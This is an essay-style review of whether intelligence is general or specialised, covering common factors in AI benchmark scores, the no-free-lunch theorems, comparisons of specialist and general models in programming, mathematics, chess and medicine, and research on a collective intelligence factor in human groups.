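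Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, summarises models' benchmark results in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve, which is steep where capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty and flattens near the top. Epoch AI can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if the new one gets nearly everything right on the tests the old one took.

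This method would produce a number for each model even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The evidence for a common factor is that the number predicts a model's individual scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match across 39 benchmarks. In a separate analysis, limited to newer benchmarks and models with at least eight scores, the first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed.

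| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance due to first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge, reading and maths | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | Six domains of creativity | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

These shares come from different methods and tests, so the gap between 50% and 81.5% doesn't mean creativity is more unified than other abilities.

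Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

### Why model scores rise together

A common factor could arise because newer and larger models are better at everything. If children aged 5 to 15 took a vocabulary test and ran a race, their results would correlate strongly, because older children know more words and run faster. Among children of the same age, the correlation might almost disappear. AI benchmark data often mix models of very different ages. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two models would rank in the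 same order on almost any benchmark.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories as between those in the same category. Epoch AI warns that these figures partly reflect the models' range of release dates and training compute. If model size explained half the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated benchmarks, that alone would give them a correlation of 0.5.

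*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tried to remove the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). The average correlation across 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the relationship, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the typical one between human mental tests. Differences in training data could explain some of the remaining correlation, since two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text.

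The thesis also claims that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In its simplest analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. When the analysis accounted for size and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, this factor split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But the factor split in almost the same way when the analysis used the curve and ignored size. The split therefore seems to come mainly from the curve, and the number of factors found depends partly on how the analysis assumes scores relate to ability.

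Even if scale explains the whole factor, we still need to know how. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

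Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. This pattern, called "Claudiness", is weak evidence for the "contingent world", in which progress in one field doesn't carry over much to others. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data are somewhat better evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry if progress did carry over. But as Epoch AI admits, they might buy the data even if training on it improved other skills.

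A better test, similar to the studies of chess lessons, would be to train a model on one skill and measure its progress on a very different one. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task that no model has been trained on. This is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what is in the models' training data.

### Whether one number is enough

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that an agent can be generally intelligent, but deny that we can reduce its general intelligence to a single number without arbitrary choices. The number would depend on how we divided up and weighted the tasks, as the averages of Barack and Jaegle's agents A and B did. One sensible model might give an agent a score of 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible one that gave a very different score.

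The choice of tests matters less when the tests are more strongly correlated. Suppose there are 20 tests with equal variance, every pair has the same correlation, and two examiners each average a different ten. If the correlation between tests is 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's study, the examiners' averages will correlate at 0.96, so they will rank the models in nearly the same order. At 0.45, which is typical of human tests, the averages will still correlate at 0.89. At 0.1, they will correlate at only 0.53, so the rankings could differ considerably.

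Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise that a single number loses less information when abilities correlate strongly, but they rely on Gardner's claim that human abilities correlate poorly. The average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50, which isn't poor, so their argument is weak against a ranking of people on mental tests, or of similar language models on standard benchmarks.

The case for seeing general intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities is much stronger when we compare different kinds of agent, because abilities that correlate in one population may not correlate in another. Skill at IQ puzzles, like skill at chess in Chollet's example, may go with other abilities in people but not in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that we don't expect from people. They conclude that neither a high IQ score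 nor one bizarre mistake is strong evidence about a machine's general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't take this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and AI models on an adapted memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People made some mistakes when they had to remember their earlier moves, but almost none when they could see a record of them. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score on picture tasks rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information.

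The researchers also compared which test conditions were relatively hard for people and for each of ten models from 2025. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's pattern of difficulty about as closely as people matched each other's. The other eight showed no such match or tended towards the opposite pattern. The comparison group had only 11 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the study shows how models can share a strong general factor and still differ from people in which conditions are hard for them.

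A single number can also be good at ranking models without measuring how much more capable one is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't represent the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines the size of each step.

### Whether humans are general

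In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) argue that human intelligence isn't general at all. They say that evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't see our blind spots. Walking feels easier to us than chess, for example, though chess is much easier for computers. This is part of their case for building specialised AI.

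Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. Ordinary chess programs now play much better than he does, and they aren't particularly difficult to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that even our best efforts to adapt can't take us far outside the tasks we evolved for.

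Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk rejected this view in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men objected that the view confuses general intelligence with Legg and Hutter's *universal* intelligence, which covers every computable environment. Hassabis holds that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He argues that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

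Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, but say it would make little difference if it were, because people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

This is a good answer to the argument from Turing machines. A laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so that standard doesn't show that the brain is unusually general. But the answer's own standard is too strict to be useful. No finite agent could meet it, so we couldn't even say that a five-year-old was more general than IBM's Watson.

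Using Carlsen as an example also confuses competence with generality. His losses to chess programs show that human skill is limited, but not that it is narrow. Malone's definition requires only achieving a wide range of goals, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

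## Does specialising make a system better at its task?

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI developers to specialise because they expect a system that concentrates on one task to do it better than a system that also has to do others. Developers can either train a system only on its task, as chess programmers do, or adapt a general model, for example by training a language model further on medical texts. An adapted model keeps much of what it learned before, so if it does well, its general training may be part of the reason.

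### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known theoretical argument for specialising comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others began publishing in the 1990s. They prove that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose three points, A, B and C, are each labelled "yes" or "no". A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict C's. One learner, the copier, always predicts that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite.

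| A | B | C | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases, as is every other learner. Whatever labels a learner is given for A and B, two labellings are still possible, one where C is "yes" and one where C is "no", and its prediction is right in exactly one of them.

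*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a similar example, in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether her oatmeal will be tasty. There are 128 possible rules for making these predictions and eight possible outcomes for the three days. Every rule is right on all three days in one outcome, wrong on one day in three outcomes, wrong on two days in another three, and wrong on all three days in the last. So all the rules have the same spread of results as well as the same average.

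Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching result for optimisation, which means searching for the best of many options. Suppose a walker in fog wants to find the highest point in a landscape. On average across all possible landscapes, going uphill would work no better than going downhill or picking new spots at random, provided she checks the same number of different spots each way, however long that takes. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest. Its performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets.

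Goldfeder and colleagues take this to mean that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem. That's correct, but one algorithm can fit many problems. Suppose only the constant labellings (yes-yes-yes and no-no-no) and the alternating ones (yes-no-yes and no-yes-no) ever occur. The copier is right only about the constant labellings, and the contrarian only about the alternating ones. A learner that gives C the same label as A is right about all four. It would be wrong about the other four possible labellings, but those never occur. So although the theorem rules out a learner that is good at every conceivable problem, it doesn't show that specialists beat one that is good at every problem we care about.

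### Structure that real problems share

The theorems average over all possible problems with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels we have seen then carry no information about the ones we haven't.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the result holds for a set of equally likely search problems. The set must be "closed under permutation", meaning that if it contains one problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling the values among the options. For the walker, this means that for every real landscape there would have to be an equally likely one with the same heights scattered at random across the map. Real hills have slopes, so going uphill usually works. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problems people meet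 in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems from very different fields share the same kind of structure. Nearly all possible datasets are random noise with high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that they have no short description, whereas real datasets usually do. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields.

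To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks and turned each column into a pixel. They then trained *convolutional networks*, which engineers designed to recognise images, on the resulting pictures. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumptions about images were useless. The networks still made good predictions, and their bias towards simple patterns accounted for nearly all of this success. The researchers also found that GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that came from short formulas. Even untrained language models with random settings gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

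Wolpert replies to arguments of this type in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He says that he never meant to recommend giving all problems equal weight, and that showing the real weights to be unequal doesn't tell us which algorithm to use unless we also show that they favour ours. He is right about the logic, but Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for this extra step. They find a preference for simplicity both in real data and in the networks.

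A system that does well on many problems may not be the best at each of them. A network designed for tables might still have predicted airline delays better than one designed for images. Goldblum and colleagues also have a partial answer to this, which is that a general procedure can choose the specialist. They calculate that if we tried 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and kept the best, its error rate on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on the test. The calculation does not account for the resources needed to try 100 million models, and resources are central to Goldfeder and colleagues' other argument.

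### Limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited energy will do better if it spends that energy on a few tasks, because dividing it among infinitely many would leave practically nothing for each. They compare this to evolution, where a trait that helps an organism in one habitat often hurts it in another. Machine-learning researchers have found a similar effect, *negative transfer*, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another.

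But training on one task can also make a model better at another, and general systems often have larger training budgets. Suppose a specialist trains for 100 hours on its task, while a generalist divides its time equally among ten tasks, and each hour on one task is worth *t* hours of practice on each of the others. If *t* is 0.5, for example, two hours of law are worth one hour of medicine. The generalist gets the equivalent of 10 + 90*t* hours of practice on each task if it trains for 100 hours in total, and 100 + 900*t* if it trains for 1,000.

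| Value of *t* | Specialist, 100 hours | Generalist, 100 hours | Generalist, 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 100 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 19 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 550 |

On equal budgets, the specialist performs better unless *t* is above 1, which could happen if the specialist had run out of useful examples of its own task. But a company that sells one model to ten industries can afford much more training than one that serves a single industry. With ten times the budget, the generalist performs better as long as the tasks help each other at all. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing when resources are equal, but general models rarely compete with specialists that have the same resources.

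Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that a general system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different questions to different parts of the network. They accept that methods based on more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a field. In their view, developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

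### Competitive programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models. OpenAI trained o1, a general model, to reason at length before answering. It then made a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. The third, o3, is a later general model.

OpenAI specialised o1 by training it further on hard programming problems, then adding a hand-designed strategy. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It also wrote test inputs and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It then scored the groups and submitted programs from the most promising ones, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem.

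OpenAI also tested the models on simulated contests from the website Codeforces, which gives its competitors ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the hand-designed strategy. Yet o3's rating was another 510 points higher without that strategy. On the IOI problems, the specialised version, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the human contestants. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem, and the system simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 had learned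 useful techniques in training, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

o3 had more training than o1-ioi, and its IOI version had fresher data, so its better results are not clear evidence for generality, though they are often taken that way. The fairest test of specialising is to compare o1 with o1-ioi, because they started as the same model, and o1-ioi, the specialist, won easily. The comparison with o3 does show that a specialist can quickly fall behind when developers build a better general model. But o3 may have practised a great deal of programming in training, so the term "general" needs some care here.

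Hand-designed strategies remained useful with newer models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) added a strategy much like o1-ioi's to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The strategy generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and took turns submitting from them. The combination reached the gold-medal standard at IOI 2025, a first for an open-weight model.

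### Mathematics, chess and proteins

Olympiad mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35.

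The two years had different problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Google had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems, which makes it partly an adapted model. The specialised AlphaProof still had one advantage, because a computer can check every step of its formal proofs, while Gemini's proofs needed human graders.

In chess, specialised engines were still far ahead of general language models in 2025. That August, OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for eight general models held by the website Kaggle. Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of around 1200. The best chess engines have ratings above 3500 on computer-chess lists. Those ratings come from a different pool of players, and newer language models may be considerably better, but the gap is so large that an engine would almost certainly still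 win. Another model in the tournament, Kimi K2, lost its match because it repeatedly failed to make a legal move, a mistake chess engines never make.

Language models play chess badly, but the type of network they use, the *transformer*, can play it well. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a fairly small transformer on 10 million games that a chess engine had annotated. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online. It played better than language models because all its training was about chess and it could learn from a strong engine's evaluation of every position.

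Goldfeder and colleagues' main scientific example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods did. They think an AI that folded both proteins and laundry would be unlikely to match it. They may be right, but AlphaFold's success doesn't test that claim. A fair test would give a general system the same protein data and at least as much computing power, and they don't report one.

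### Medicine

The most direct comparisons come from medicine, and their results conflict. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 compared general models with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions using the medical literature.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general models did better than specialised clinical tools in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the study in June 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of the medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, both clinical tools. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

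Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They showed doctors pairs of answers without saying which system had written them. On accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, and the rest were ties. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and it came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

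| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions from doctors | 100, from a hospital's version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who judged the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| How they judged | Each answer separately, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
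| Better on these questions | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the type of system that did best was the one the doctors had been using when they asked the questions. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may use the two tools for different purposes. If so, both results could be right, each for the environment its questions came from.

That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenEvidence also won, by a smaller margin, when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues had a panel of AI models grade the HealthBench answers, while Feng and colleagues used doctors, so the method of judging probably matters too. Length may also have hurt GPT-5.5's results. It gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and all four systems had more wins than losses on accuracy when their answer was longer.

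Both studies have drawn complaints about fairness. One reviewer wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that "fundamental flaws" in the first version of Vishwanath and colleagues' paper undermined its conclusions. Spichak (2026) explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that reviewers worried the general models had seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added the 100 real questions. OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers say they disclosed their interests properly.

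OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Feng and colleagues' study, ran the survey and paid the doctors, although none of the researchers work for the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 finished the survey. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, and the doctors without accounts preferred OpenEvidence less strongly. I would not treat either study as decisive. Neither measured whether patients did better, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, says there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improve patients' outcomes.

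Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is a cleaner test of specialisation. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with questions that required models to assess a scientific article. Google's MedGemma scored about the same as the general Gemma 3, and only one pair in the study differed significantly.

*HealMed* (2026) seems more favourable to specialists, but much of the advantage it reports may come from reasoning rather than medical training. On the paper's questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B averaged 61.3%, while Qwen2.5-72B, the general model it was built on, averaged 47.3%. HuatuoGPT-o1's developers had also trained it to reason before answering. Another general model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 37.8% to 58.1% when the researchers switched on its reasoning, without any medical training. The newer general model Claude Sonnet 5 averaged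 more than 70%.

*HIVMedQA* (2025) tested models on questions about treating HIV and found that medical models other than MedGemma did no better than general ones. It suggests that training on a narrow set of medical texts can reduce the flexibility with language that a model needs for ambiguous cases. Some medical models have also had no training in working through complicated cases.

### Cost, speed and reliability

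A specialist can be worth using even if a general model would give slightly better answers. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA argued that small language models should do most of the work in *AI agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. Most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. They propose recording what an agent asks its large model to do, finding the common types of request, and training a small model for each. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

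If a small model costs a twentieth as much per request as a large one and handles 60% of an agent's requests, the agent's running costs would fall by 57%. But small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent will complete 20 steps in a row about 82% of the time, compared with 54% if each step succeeds 97% of the time. The saving is real only if the small model is nearly as reliable as the large one at its own step, or if the agent can detect its mistakes cheaply. The NVIDIA researchers mostly offer arguments and estimates, not a test of complete agents with and without specialists.

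General models can have the advantage of small size too. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases. General models scored highest, led by GPT-5.2 at 39.2%. The paper says medical models perform well for their size, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence, since both scores are very low and Google hasn't said how big Flash is. Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters as MedGemma, scored 15.4%.

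### Tasks that favour a specialist

Chess suits a specialised system well because the rules never change, a program can play itself as often as its developers like, and every game ends with a clear result. Little of what a language model learns from ordinary text helps it calculate moves, so in the earlier example *t* would be close to zero. Predicting protein structures is similar in some ways, because the inputs look nothing like everyday language and scientists can check predictions against measured shapes.

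Medical advice is much less self-contained than chess. A doctor's question may involve statistics, drug interactions, an unusual family situation and a badly worded sentence, and a model can learn about all of these from non-medical text. A model trained only on medical papers would miss much of this. Programming contests have exact scoring, like chess, but they also require reading a problem in ordinary language and finding a new method, which may be why general models caught up with specialised ones in these contests.

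Specialised systems also depend on stable conditions. *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (Torres Montoya, 2018) argues that a narrow solution can be more efficient as long as the problem stays within its scope, while a general one is better for unpredictable environments.

Users can divide the work between the two types of system. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre in Boston, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple questions such as the dose of a drug. He asks a general model when he wants a second opinion on a tricky case.

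## What does it mean for a group to have specialised or general intelligence?

A doctor who divides her questions between two AI systems forms a small group with them. By Malone's definitions, the group's specialised intelligence is how effectively it achieves a given goal, and its general intelligence is how versatile it is across goals. In Hunt's *We need to reconsider how we work as a team*, Marcus Credé, a psychologist at Iowa State University, illustrates the difference with a Marine Corps fire team, which he says is great at its job but wouldn't do well at surgery.

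Groups can be versatile in at least two ways. A hospital can treat a wide range of illnesses because it employs a specialist for each. A team of three might be versatile because its members work well together whatever the task. Most research on the general intelligence of groups examines whether small teams that do well at one task also tend to do well at others.

### Goals that no member holds

Anyone who judges a group's intelligence has to choose a goal for the group and decide who belongs to it. Malone told strategy+business that none of the members need share that goal. We might score the pedestrians on a busy New York pavement by how evenly they spread out, although each only wants to get somewhere without bumping into anyone. An economist might score a region's buyers and sellers by how efficiently they allocate society's resources, although most are looking after their own interests.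 Even one person's neurons could count as a group for Malone, because he requires only separate individuals that act together and depend on one another to some extent.

An ant colony is a clearer case, because no ant could understand the goal. In 1989, Goss and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with two branches, one about twice as long as the other. Each ant left a chemical trail and tended to follow the stronger trail. Ants that took the short branch got back sooner, so the trail there built up faster and attracted more ants, until most of the colony was using it. The colony found the shorter route even though no ant compared the two.

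When the researchers opened the short branch only after the ants had marked the long one, the colony mostly stayed on the long one. By Malone's definitions, the colony had specialised intelligence for finding the shorter route when both branches were open from the start, but much less in an environment that differed only in when the short branch opened.

Because the observer is free to choose a goal for the group, the chosen goal may predict its behaviour poorly. If a café on one side of the street starts giving away coffee, the pedestrians will crowd around it, and anyone who thought they were trying to spread out will have predicted badly. By Dennett's test, spreading out evenly was never the crowd's goal, just a side effect of people avoiding each other. We can still score the crowd on its spacing under Malone's definition, which requires only that a group act in ways that seem intelligent.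 But that score measures how useful the crowd's behaviour is to us, and we have little reason to expect the same result when conditions change.

### Measuring a group's effectiveness

Once we have chosen a goal, we can often measure a group's effectiveness with ordinary statistics. 1cademy's *Observing Specialized Intelligence in Groups* suggests profit margins and productivity for businesses, and economic and social indicators for societies. For markets, it suggests liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price, and how quickly prices adjust to news. If a company announces bad results at 9.00, a market where its share price settles by 9.02 is more effective by the second measure than one where it settles at 9.30.

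These statistics depend on the environment as well as the group. A company with no competitors can waste a lot of money and still have a high profit margin, so it is only fair to compare companies in similar markets.

Researchers who define collective intelligence as a general ability sometimes measure something closer to specialised intelligence. Gupta, who defines it this way, studied 476 open-source software teams over 18 months using an index of how well each project maintained the quality of its code. The teams' circumstances changed, so the index reflects some ability to adapt, but only within one kind of work.

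A group's results don't tell us whether its members would have achieved more by working differently. The psychologist Ivan Steiner addressed this in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972) with a simple formula:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

A group's potential productivity is what it would achieve if it made the best use of its members' abilities and resources. Process losses are the productivity it loses through poor coordination or weak motivation.

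Suppose three people working alone can pack 40, 35 and 25 boxes an hour, which gives them a potential of 100. Together, they pack only 82, so their process losses are 18 boxes an hour. They might lose 10 of those because they share a tape dispenser, and the other 8 because each slacks off a little when the others are there.

A group's potential depends on the task. If a group has to solve a riddle and anyone's correct answer will do, its potential is at least its best solver's. Climbers who are roped together can go only as fast as the slowest. We can't observe potential directly, so researchers usually estimate it from people who do the task alone. Sometimes a group does better than this estimate, for example because one member's remark gives another an idea, and the estimated losses are then negative.

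If the same groups had small process losses on every task, then knowing how well a group packs boxes would help us predict how well it plans a budget. That would be a reason to think groups have a general ability of their own.

### The search for a c factor

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris, Malone and colleagues (2010) looked for a general ability in groups, using the method psychologists use to find the g factor in individuals. They gave many groups the same set of tasks and checked whether groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. They called the common factor *c*.

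To get a variety of tasks, they drew on the psychologist Joseph McGrath's classification, which has four main types. Woolley describes these types in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*.

| Type | What it requires | Tasks in the 2010 research |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Producing many different ideas | Listing uses for a brick |
| Choose | Agreeing on the best or correct answer | Solving visual puzzles from an IQ test; making a moral judgement |
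| Negotiate | Settling conflicting aims | Planning a shopping trip with one shared car |
| Execute | Coordinating physical actions | Typing a long text into a shared document |

The research involved 699 people in two studies. In one, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 and averaged 0.28. The other study had 152 groups of two to five people, and some of these groups did ten tasks instead of five.

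Each group then did another task that didn't count towards *c*. The groups of three played draughts against a computer. The groups in the larger study designed and built a model house, garage and swimming pool with limited materials and under strict building rules.

| | 40 groups | 152 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the first factor | 43% | 44% |
| Variance due to the next factor | 18% | 20% |
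| Correlation of *c* with the further task | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of members' average intelligence with the further task | 0.18 | 0.18 |

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), which summarises the earlier work, reports the 0.28 figure. The two correlations for average intelligence weren't statistically significant. But when 63 people did the building task alone, their intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33.

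Woolley and colleagues also looked for characteristics of groups with a high *c*. Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of only 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members could judge emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), which the researchers call social sensitivity. In some groups, members wore badges that recorded who was speaking, and the groups in which a few people took most of the turns had a lower *c* (−0.41). Groups with more women had a higher *c* (0.23), mostly because women did better on the photograph test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict *c*.

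The 43% seems to match IQ tests, in which, according to the researchers, the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance. But this share depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first factor's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

If five tests correlate at 0.28, a single factor explains 42% of the variance in scores, close to the actual result. Ten tests with the same correlation would give only 35%, and five uncorrelated tests would still give 20%. Five tests that correlate as strongly as people's mental tests do would give about 58%, so groups' scores on different tasks are noticeably less correlated than individuals' scores.

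The smaller study also had only forty groups. Its correlation of 0.19 between *c* and average intelligence has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.47, so that study alone couldn't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

The same team later found a common factor in groups that communicated only by text. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), the first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in face-to-face groups and 41% in online groups. The photograph test predicted *c* equally well in both, even though the online groups couldn't see each other's faces. Malone concluded that the test measures a broader ability to work out what other people are thinking. It may not measure that ability very precisely, though. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that people who aren't autistic often score close to the maximum,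 which makes it hard to distinguish between them.

### Failed replications and other explanations

Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis (2016) tested 86 online groups of three to five people and found no *c* factor. The groups suggested ways to attract tourists to a town, chose two of four college applicants and planned a shopping trip. They also did a more complex task, maximising the profits of a sweet factory. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) report in *g versus c* that only three of the six correlations between these tasks were positive. The factory task correlated with the others at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15.

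The first factor accounted for 42% of the variance, close to the 2010 figure, but Barlow and Dennis extracted it from only three tasks, and three unrelated tasks would give 33%. Rowe and colleagues doubt that the tasks were reliable tests, which weakens the result as evidence against *c*. There are only six ways to choose two applicants out of four, so a careless group could easily get a good score by luck, and a score that depends on luck won't correlate with scores on other tasks.

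Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found a common factor but attributed it to the members' own intelligence. They ran three studies in Britain and India with 26, 40 and 40 groups, 312 people in all. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups' scores, and neither the number of women nor turn-taking had the predicted effect.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta's groups did standard mental tests, such as filling in missing letters and completing visual patterns. One clever member can solve such problems for everyone, which is harder when four people have to type into the same document without getting in each other's way.

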